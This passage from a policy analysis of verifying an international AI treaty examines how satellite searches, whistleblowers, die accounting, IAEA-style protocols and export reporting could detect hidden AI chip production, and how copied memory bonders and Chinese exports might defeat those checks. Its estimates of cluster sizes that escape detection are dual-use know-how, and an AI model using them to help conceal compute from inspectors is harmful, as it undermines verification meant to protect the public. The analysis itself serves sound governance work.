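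The number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 100 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity. The ten-megawatt limit for satellites comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognized every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. If someone is actively concealing a cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that it could reach 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected.

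Satellite searches need less than a year of preparation, and governments already carry them out. How long they stay useful depends on the treaty's limit. Under MIRI's draft they are inadequate from the first day, because 1,000 H100s can break the limit in a month. Under the loosest proposals, which allow training up to 10^27 operations, breaking the limit within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, and satellites could probably find a cluster that large. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same capability would need fewer than 10,000 H100s after two years and about 1,000 after four.

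The median time to copy a bonder is 4.6 years. Under a loose treaty, a state might therefore begin making unrecorded chips at roughly the same time as dangerous clusters become too small for satellites to detect. The two failures together would be harder to manage than either alone, because the state can then both make new chips and hide them. If only large clusters were dangerous, a state with copied bonders would have trouble using its chips unseen. A state that can hide small clusters has only old chips to put in them as long as the tool-based check works.

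Spreading the chips out could bring that point forward. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. Thirty such sites would hold a year's output from ten base-case bonders. The sites would have to train one model together over ordinary distances, which is still slower than training in one place. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents, in one case exchanging updates only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can work for the largest models.

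Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on fabs to weaken as the limits fall, but later than the search for hidden chips, because a secret fab would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Memory stacking, however, doesn't need a fab if the dies are stored or diverted. It needs only a room of bonders, which could be smaller than a data centre with 100 H100s, so control over stacking may fail before the search for hidden chips does.

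### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Verification through people depends less on the supply chain than any other layer. In less than a year, governments could set up confidential reporting and regular interviews and expand intelligence work. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognize false statements. They also suggest that staff regularly meet inspectors in person, so that an employer cannot easily keep them quiet. Cash rewards and anonymity would also help.

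This layer is stronger when more people know about a secret project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A project known to 300 people would then have a 95% chance of exposure within a year, and one known to 30 would have a 26% chance. The 1% is invented, and real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. The comparison still shows that a small project is less likely to be exposed, and a bonder project could be small. A team of at most 15 mastered the centrifuge in 1960, and a few dozen people might be enough to build and run ten bonders.

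Those bonders are useless on their own, however. Someone must also divert the dies, package the chips and run the data centre, and each step involves people with no connection to the toolmakers. So domestic toolmaking does not weaken this layer directly, and it gives more people something to reveal. A large legal toolmaking industry does make covert orders easier to hide, because an engineer who builds bonders at work has no reason to be suspicious of an order for ten more.

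Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. The effect should be smaller for work with physical machines. Intelligence agencies took between 6 and 34 years to discover centrifuge programmes, which is a better reason for caution. These human methods can be ready first, but nobody can say how many violations they would catch.

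### When to start each replacement

The parties should start work on a replacement verification layer early enough to have it ready by the earliest plausible date for a copy of the controlled tools. They have to choose what probability counts as plausible. If they choose 10%, and the chance of a copy reaches 10% in year 3, they have to start work on a layer with a two-year lead time by year 1.

If the parties began the same layer in year 3, it would be ready in year 5. With a median copying time of 4.6 years, there would be about a 60% chance that the tool-based check had already failed by then. Waiting for proof that the tools had been copied would be worse. If news of a working copy took a year to get out and the replacement then took two years, the treaty would go three years without either check.

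The table applies the rule using the longest lead time in each range, because a late layer would leave a gap in verification and there is little harm in having one early. The last column uses the wider survival curve, on which the chance of a copy reaches 10% after only two years.

| Replacement | Lead time | Latest start, if a copy is plausible by year 3 | Latest start, if by year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
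| Factory inspections, chip registry, satellite searches, human sources | Under 1 year | Year 2 | Year 1 |
| Die accounting | 1 to 3 years | Year 0 | 1 year before |
| Sensors in data centres | 1 to 3 years | Year 0 | 1 year before |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2 to 4 years | 1 year before | 2 years before |
| Tamper-proof enclosures with a monitoring processor | 2 to 5 years | 2 years before | 3 years before |
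| Metering built into new chips | 5.5 to 8 years | 5 years before | 6 years before |

Year 0 is when the state starts trying to copy the tools, not when the treaty begins. If China's effort is counted from the American controls of December 2024, it reached year 2 in December 2026. On the wider curve, every start date in the table has already passed, even if Naura's bonder does not work yet. China therefore has no date left to wait for, and the rule now sets only the order of work. Inspectors would enter toolmakers' and packaging plants as soon as a treaty takes effect, die accounting would begin as soon as someone has designed it, and on-chip methods would be a long-term investment.

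Much of this can begin without a treaty. Governments can pay for sensors and enclosures, and invite experts to try to break them, during negotiations. Avellar and Grunewald point out that enforcing export controls would test many of the same methods. Such tests would be less demanding than verifying a treaty, since a smuggler has fewer resources than a state, but they would reveal simple failures like the replica servers.

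Starting early has risks. The money would be wasted if no treaty followed, and one side might reject devices that the other had developed alone, suspecting hidden functions. Baker and colleagues therefore favour simple, published designs that both sides can examine and perhaps develop together. Intrusive inspections could also use up goodwill that a new treaty needs for other things, which is a reason to build the most intrusive layers early but switch them on late, as the automatic tightening clause would do.

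Another reason to start early is that inspectors can test a new layer properly only while the old one still works. During a year of overlap, they could compare the number of dies that left the memory plants with the number that known bonders had placed. A mismatch would mean one of the counts was wrong, and inspectors could look for the cause while they still had good reason to think that no unknown bonders existed. With one year of overlap, the two-year layer in the example would have to start at year 0.

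### What the early check leaves behind

If the tool-based check works for a few years, inspectors will have a reliable count of the chips and chip-making tools in each country. They would start from a rough count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors with access to sales records and data centres should be able to reduce that number further.

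The chip count starts to become outdated when a copied bonder begins working. Suppose that by then inspectors have narrowed the number of missing chips in one country to 20,000. One base-case bonder makes memory for 15,000 accelerators a year, so the number that might be hidden would double in 16 months, or in seven weeks with ten bonders. Inspectors would not know when production had begun, so they would have to add the possible extra chips from the earliest plausible date, whether or not anyone was making them.

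Ordinary wear also makes the count less reliable. Chips fail, owners replace them, and technicians take parts from one bonder to repair another. These changes are harmless if someone records them, but a year of unrecorded changes gives a cheater many ways to hide a real removal. Regular visits can keep the list of declared chips and tools accurate for as long as the treaty lasts, but they cannot restore confidence that the list is complete.

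The old count would still have some value. The chips that were missing at the start wear out after about five years, so by then the remaining concern is new production. Inspectors would also know which plants once had bonders, who serviced them and how many dies each line normally used, and they would start there when looking for signs of diversion.

### How nuclear safeguards changed after Iraq

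Nuclear inspectors have already had to replace a method that checked declared sites accurately but missed everything else. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared nuclear material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been working on uranium enrichment since the early 1980s, partly in other buildings at the same site.

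One of Iraq's enrichment methods was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Iraq made much of the equipment itself. Foreign governments were watching for purchases of modern enrichment technology, so an obsolete process attracted less attention. A secret programme that copied a ten-year-old bonder would also attract less attention.

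The IAEA first responded by using powers it already had. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and required states to submit designs for new facilities before building them. In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, because it was supposed to take two years. The reform took four years, ending in May 1997 when the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state could add to its existing one.

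The protocol widened what states report and where inspectors may go. States must describe nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. They must declare where they make certain equipment, including centrifuge rotors, and report exports of listed equipment every quarter. Inspectors can visit other locations with 24 hours' notice, or other buildings on a site they are already inspecting with two hours' notice. They can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. An AI treaty could apply the same measures to bonders by requiring declarations from domestic toolmakers and export reports that would reveal new equipment suppliers, and by allowing short-notice visits to packaging plants.

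The wider reporting brought hidden work to light in 2004, when South Korea, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The IAEA will state that a country has no undeclared material only if the protocol is in force there and the agency's inspectors have finished a broader evaluation. Where the protocol is not in force, the agency certifies only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. Under the automatic tightening clause, the certificate for toolmakers would work the same way.

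Adoption was slow because the protocol was voluntary. China brought it into force in 2002, most of the European Union in 2004 and the United States in 2009, 18 years after the discoveries in Iraq. By 2025 it was in force in about 140 states, but not in Egypt or in Argentina and Brazil, which both have enrichment technology. North Korea never accepted the protocol and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021 without ratifying it, and stopped both times when relations with Western governments broke down.

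If an AI treaty followed that timetable after a state copied a bonder in year 5, governments would agree on new rules in year 11, and the United States would apply them in year 23. The states with the most to hide could refuse them. The drafters can avoid both the delay and the refusals by making toolmaker inspections and die accounting a condition of joining, with start dates in the original text. That would make the treaty harder to sign. But the IAEA had to ask for wider access from states that already had the benefits of membership, and some of them were still refusing nearly three decades later.

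## Whether equipment exports by the copying state weaken verification elsewhere

A state that has learned to build bonders can equip its own factories, which undermines the tool-based check only in that country. It can also export bonders, which could undermine the check in countries that would never have built their own.

### How a new supplier breaks the record

A country without toolmakers will build no bonders of its own for a long time, so calculating the ceiling on its secret output depends almost entirely on a complete record of sales. Today inspectors could compile that record from the books of a few firms such as Hanmi, ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa. Once another supplier starts exporting, inspectors also need its books so they can add its sales to the total. If it refuses to open them, they no longer know how many bonders any of its possible customers own.

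Suppose a new toolmaker finishes 60 bonders in a year, installs 40 at home and exports 20, and inspectors find 58 of the 60. At the base-case rate of 15,000 accelerators per bonder, the missing two could supply memory for 30,000 accelerators a year. The world's possible secret output rises by only that amount. But the two machines could be in any country the inspectors cannot rule out, so they have to raise their ceiling on secret output by 30,000 accelerators a year for each of those countries. If there are 20 such countries, the two missing machines weaken assurance about all 20.

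Exports will probably start later than copying, because a foreign chipmaker will usually want a machine that another factory has already qualified and that comes with spare parts and a service contract. Customers under embargo are less demanding, and they are the ones inspectors would worry about.

A rough calculation shows how much Chinese exports could weaken the check in a country without toolmakers. Suppose such a country has a 5% chance of building its own bonder by the end of 2032. On the earlier estimates, China has about a 60% chance of having a usable bonder by the end of 2029. If it does, and exports take three more years to begin, suppose there is a 20% chance that an unrecorded Chinese bonder has reached this country by then. The chance that the check still works there falls from 95% to 84%, which is 0.95 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.2). If good reporting cut the 20% to 2%, the chance would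 be 94%. All the inputs except the 60% are invented, but nearly all of the loss in this example comes from missing records rather than from the exports themselves.

### What the buyer still needs

Besides a bonder, the buyer needs memory and logic dies, bonding materials, test equipment and engineers who know how to adjust the machine. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the United States have memory fabs, so an unrecorded bonder could be used there immediately. Most other countries would have to import the dies.

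However, the imports would be small. By the earlier estimates, 1,000 accelerators need about 200 memory wafers and, even at SMIC's worst reported yield, about 80 logic wafers. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so a dozen carriers could hold the whole supply. The importing state's lack of a fab therefore protects verification only if inspectors account for the dies made at existing fabs.

An inexperienced buyer would be easier to catch. If its stacks failed as often as those of the barely working copy, it would need about 1,400 memory wafers for the same output, and that many would be much harder to take from a fab unnoticed. Technicians from the toolmaker could raise the yield, but each of them would also know where the machine was.

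The danger comes mostly from ordinary sales, in which a company does not know what its customer is planning and has no duty to tell an inspectorate about the machine. A government willing to secretly supply a cheater with bonders, dies and technicians could more easily send finished accelerators. A thousand H100s fill only 125 standard servers, and the buyer could use them at once. Secretly transferring bonders makes more sense if the buyer wants to keep producing accelerators after its supplier stops helping.

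### What China exports now

China already exports billions of dollars' worth of chip-making equipment, but no public figure appears to isolate the bonders used for HBM. The best available totals are for customs categories. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Semiconductor Device Manufacturing Equipment Under HS Code 848620* puts 2025 exports of machines that make chips and other semiconductor devices at $2.15 billion. Exports in the category that includes bonders were $2.71 billion, according to TradeInt's *China Export Data for Semiconductor Mask Reticle Equipment Under HS Code 848640*. Parts came to another $3.20 billion, according to TradeInt's page about code 848690.

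| Customs category | China's exports, 2025 | What the category mixes together |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making semiconductor devices (848620) | $2.15 billion | Old and new processes, and probably machines for solar cells |
| Machines for assembly, mask-making and handling (848640) | $2.71 billion | Bonders of every kind, mask tools, loaders and lifting equipment |
| Parts (848690) | $3.20 billion | Parts for all kinds of chip-making machines |

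Together these categories come to about $8.1 billion. SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's trade association, put worldwide equipment sales at $135.1 billion in 2025. Comparing the two figures directly would overstate China's role, because solar cells are also semiconductor devices and the export categories appear to include equipment for making them. The exporters named on TradeInt's page about wafer-making machines include a solar company and a photovoltaic materials firm.

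The $2.71 billion total for assembly and handling machines is surprisingly high. Singapore, where ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa have their headquarters, led the world in this category in 2023 with exports of $3.16 billion, according to OEC's *848640 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)*. China was the largest importer. Chinese bonder makers are unlikely to have nearly matched Singapore two years later, since CSET and Dohmen and Feldgoise found falling market shares for Chinese bonding and packaging tools. Much of the total probably consists of simpler machines, used equipment, or machines that foreign companies made in China.

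Customs records also identify exporters poorly. TradeInt lists a South Korean procurement firm among the exporters of assembly machines and a garment company among the exporters of parts. Only one listed name, Shenzhen Xinyichang Technology, suggests a bonding tool, and that company is best known for machines that attach LED chips to their mounts, which takes much less precision than stacking memory. TradeInt's page does not show what the company shipped or where. At SemiAnalysis's price of $1.25 million, one advanced thermocompression bonder would make up less than 0.05% of the category's 2025 total, so inspectors could not spot it there.

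There is even less information about destinations. The latest country breakdown covers only March 2024, when China exported $374 million of chip-making equipment of all kinds, according to the trade-data site OEC. The United States, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Taiwan and Singapore bought the most. Sales to Russia, which Western suppliers had cut off after the invasion of Ukraine, rose almost tenfold in a year, though only to about $17 million. At the March 2024 pace, China's total annual exports would have been $4.5 billion, so either exports grew by some 80% in little more than a year or the two sources' figures cover different things. TradeInt's records from mid-2026 list shipments to Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan and Armenia, but give no amounts.

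Customs records may not show where a chip-making machine ends up or where its maker is based. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reported that China imported only about $2 billion of chip tools directly from the United States in 2025, yet three American toolmakers each earned more than 30% of their fiscal-year sales in China. Many of their machines arrived from Southeast Asia. Chinese machines could leave China by similar routes. *Marginalizing Europe* (Weber and Laha, 2026) describes Vietnam and Malaysia as major transshipment hubs for Chinese chips and computers.

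Market shares give a better idea of which tools China could export. CSET found that in 2024 Chinese firms had 69% of the world market for machines that test simple components, but less than 1% for atomic layer deposition tools, which build up material one layer of atoms at a time and are needed to make advanced chips. But these figures combine domestic and foreign sales, and CSET's data do not show where the machines were sold.

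Company accounts suggest that foreign sales of the more relevant tools are still tiny. ACM Research, a California company that does most of its manufacturing in Shanghai, markets its machines, including plating equipment for chip packaging, in North America, Europe and other parts of Asia. Yet in 2024 it earned $775.75 million in mainland China and $6.37 million everywhere else, according to Stock Analysis' *ACM Research, Inc. (ACMR)*. The foreign share was under 1%, down by more than a third from the year before. Naura has not named the customers for its hybrid bonder, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are abroad.

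For most chip-making equipment, treaty designers can worry less about exports of mature tools than of advanced ones. Bonders are an exception, because a machine equal to a 2015 model might be good enough for a secret programme. A Chinese toolmaker and export officials might both regard such a machine as an ordinary product for foreign packaging plants.

### How centrifuges spread through Pakistan

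Pakistan is an example from nuclear history of a copying state that became a supplier. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used the designs for its own programme, and Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, call this second-tier proliferation. In first-tier proliferation, technology leaks from companies or state programmes in countries that belong to the formal nuclear exporters' groups. In second-tier proliferation, developing countries trade with one another, each supplying what another lacks. Braun and Chyba warned that if these trading rings kept growing, members would stop needing the original suppliers and export controls would become "moot". Trade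 within a ring would also make a weapons programme cheaper and faster, leaving other governments less time to react.

The best-known exchange was a barter. North Korea provided plans for its Nodong missile, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge drawings and components that same year. Pakistan was short of hard currency, and North Korea wanted a uranium route to the bomb because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium programme. Neither side's motive had much to do with selling equipment, so a forecast of bonder exports based on toolmakers' finances could miss such a deal.

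The network also shows why checking one supplier's books may not be enough. Braun and Chyba drew on revelations from Malaysia, South Africa and Turkey as well as from Pakistan and its customers. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya, and an inspector would not have found them in the Pakistani programme's accounts. A bonder can also be shipped in parts. Its bonding head, cameras and moving stage could come from different countries under the customs code for components, which is China's largest export category of the three.

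Having a supplier did not guarantee success. Iran and North Korea went on to enrich uranium after years of work by their own engineers. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had received large numbers of centrifuge casings but hardly any of the rotors that spin inside them. A country with a bonder but no dies would be in much the same position.

Braun and Chyba's wider prediction now looks too pessimistic. Only North Korea has become a nuclear-armed state since 2004, and its first test used plutonium. But the exposure of Khan's network helped prevent more sales, and governments learned of the network only after the technology had reached three countries.

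### China and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

China's own nuclear exports became more restrained. Braun and Chyba note that in 1990 the arms control specialist Lewis Dunn described new nuclear suppliers, except China, as relatively cautious so far. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. Under American pressure, China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. It joined the Zangger Committee, an exporters' group, in 1997 and the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear sales, in 2004.

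China also gained from its restraint when, in 1998, the United States let a long-delayed nuclear cooperation agreement take effect, opening the way to sales of American reactor technology. A treaty that offered China secure access to equipment it still cannot make, such as advanced lithography machines, might win similar promises about bonder exports. The offer would lose value as Chinese toolmakers caught up, so it is best made early.

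Official restraint did not stop every company from exporting. Braun and Chyba report that, according to unnamed American officials, North Korea acquired 20 tons of a solvent used in plutonium reprocessing from a Chinese firm around 2002. After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, although the group's rules forbid such sales to countries that keep some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors. China argued that an agreement from before 2004 covered the new reactors. The group, which works by consensus, could not stop the sale.

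However, the Pakistani reactors harmed verification less than the ring magnets did. IAEA inspectors monitor the reactors, so they know where the reactors are and how they are being used. Even if selling to a risky customer is bad policy, the inspectors' count can still be correct if the sale is recorded.

### When a copying state would hold back

China restricts exports of technology in fields where it leads. In December 2023 it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, and in July 2025 it began to require licences for exporting technology used to make battery cathodes. That October it announced a similar requirement for some machines that make lithium batteries, then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. Weber and Laha argue that dominance in rare earths has given China leverage over its competitors, and they expect China to use any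 dominance in chip manufacturing the same way.

China has no such lead in bonders. If it refused to sell to a company that could buy from Hanmi, it would lose the sale and gain nothing. It would have leverage over countries that Hanmi could not supply, but only if it were willing to sell to them under some conditions, and those countries would include the ones outside a treaty. The suspension of the battery rules also suggests that China treats export controls as something to bargain with. In the next tariff dispute, it could drop a promise to restrict bonder sales unless a treaty made the promise binding.

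Chinese toolmakers that cannot earn much at home have good reason to export. An industry association official told Yicai in November 2026 that dozens of Chinese firms now make equipment for every stage of chip production, with no major differences between their products (Yicai Global, *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). Hsiao found that the two largest profit increases among listed toolmakers in the first half of 2026 depended heavily on items unrelated to selling equipment. According to Weber and Laha, a 2020 government policy also promised to help integrated circuit companies export.

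Other subsidized industries have eventually exported their surplus production. Weber and Laha report that subsidies made up 8% of Chinese companies' revenues in 2024, twice the share in European OECD countries. They describe how the resulting overcapacity in computing hardware leads to more exports. However, their evidence concerns chips and computers rather than chip-making tools, and a buyer can replace a chip supplier more easily than a machine its engineers have spent months adjusting.

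Li describes full order books and component delays at Chinese toolmakers, so for now a firm that exported a machine might have to keep a domestic customer waiting. Even the ambitious firms talk mainly about the home market. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that the toolmaker AMEC plans to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment categories within five years through its own development and acquisitions. Although the headline mentions global expansion, the article presents the plan as a way to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. Large-scale exports of Chinese bonders therefore seem unlikely before 2028, but a slump in Chinese chip investment could bring them forward.

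Joining a treaty would give China a stronger reason to restrain its equipment exports than either profit or leverage. A member that has limited its own AI development is worse off whenever another country becomes able to make AI chips unobserved, and China has more neighbours capable of building a chip industry than the United States has. If China stayed outside the treaty, it would have little to lose from selling bonders to other non-members, and it might welcome having more countries make AI chips outside the treaty.

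Export licences would help inspectors even if China approved every application, because the licence office would have to record who is selling what to whom. Inspectors could use those records to update their count. If China instead informally ordered toolmakers to avoid certain customers, inspectors would have no records to examine.

### Sales to members and outsiders

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members may sell chip-making equipment to one another with the Executive Council's consent, but generally not to outsiders, so the equipment should go only where inspectors can follow it. Taiwan would be an immediate problem because it might be unable to sign. Scher and colleagues propose copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement that includes the United States. Taiwan would declare itself bound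 by the AI treaty's principles and open its plants to inspectors. For equipment sales, it would make sense to treat any territory with full inspections as a member, whatever its legal status.

A ban on sales to outsiders binds only sellers in countries that have joined the treaty. If China copied the bonder and stayed out, South Korean firms would lose customers to Chinese ones, and inspectors could no longer track the machines those customers bought. If China joined, the United States could use the Executive Council's veto to block Chinese exports and protect its allies' toolmakers, and China could block South Korean exports in return. A toolmaker with a foreign order and no realistic hope of approval would be tempted to ship the machine as parts. Automatically approving sales to declared and inspected factories would reduce that temptation.

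The definition of controlled equipment also needs work, because Scher and colleagues leave the full list to an annex. The annex would have to cover bonding heads sold separately as well as whole machines. Otherwise a company could export most of a bonder without reporting anything.

Complete reporting would follow each machine from the workshop to the scrapyard:

1. The toolmaker gives every bonder and every separate bonding head a serial number, and inspectors compare the number finished with the parts it bought.
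2. The exporting state notifies the treaty's technical body before a machine leaves, with the buyer's name and the factory's address.
3. The importing state confirms delivery, and inspectors see the machine in place.
4. The owner reports any move, resale or major repair.
5. Inspectors watch the machine's destruction or keep it on the list.

Reports from both the seller and the buyer matter because either may make mistakes or lie. If only the seller reports a machine, it has gone missing in transit. If only the buyer reports it, it came from a supplier that inspectors have overlooked.

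Quarterly reports like those the IAEA's Additional Protocol requires would be too slow. In three months, one base-case bonder could supply memory for 3,750 accelerators, nearly four times the treaty-relevant quantity. Advance notice could allow inspectors to arrive at the same time as the machine.

### When exports spread the problem

Exports do the most damage when the buyer has dies and the seller does not report.

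| Buyer | Seller reports every machine | Seller does not report |
|---|---|---|
| Member with its own memory and logic dies | Inspectors add the machine to their count and visit it | The check fails in the buyer's country |
| Member that must import dies, with die accounting at the fabs | Inspectors add the machine to their count and visit it | Large-scale production would probably come to light, but a thousand accelerators might not |
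| Member that must import dies, without die accounting | Inspectors add the machine to their count and visit it | The check fails once dies arrive |
| Country outside the treaty | Inspectors know how many machines it has but cannot visit them | Only intelligence agencies could find the machines |

A reported equipment sale allows some verification even when the buyer is outside the treaty. If inspectors know that a country has bought four bonders, they can still estimate its maximum output, though they must assume that all four are stacking memory for AI chips.

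Exports by an inspected toolmaker could strengthen the treaty. Countries would trust an offer of assured supply more if they could buy from both China and South Korea, because neither government alone could cut them off. They would have less reason to develop their own bonders, so the tool-based check would last longer in those countries.

If China joins a treaty and accepts inspections of its toolmakers, its exports need not shorten the time the check works elsewhere. The treaty would already need those inspections to verify China's own production, so extending them to exports would require little more than shipping notices and visits to buyers. If China stays out or refuses the inspections, other governments should expect that, soon after the first qualified Chinese bonder goes on sale abroad, they will lose the check in countries that can get dies. The treaty could require stricter inspections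 of packaging plants in every importing country once that bonder goes on sale.

Members could also protect themselves by declaring every bonder they buy, whoever made it, and opening their packaging plants to visits. This would let honest countries show what they own without the seller's cooperation, and inspectors could concentrate on the other countries. It would not expose a buyer determined to cheat.
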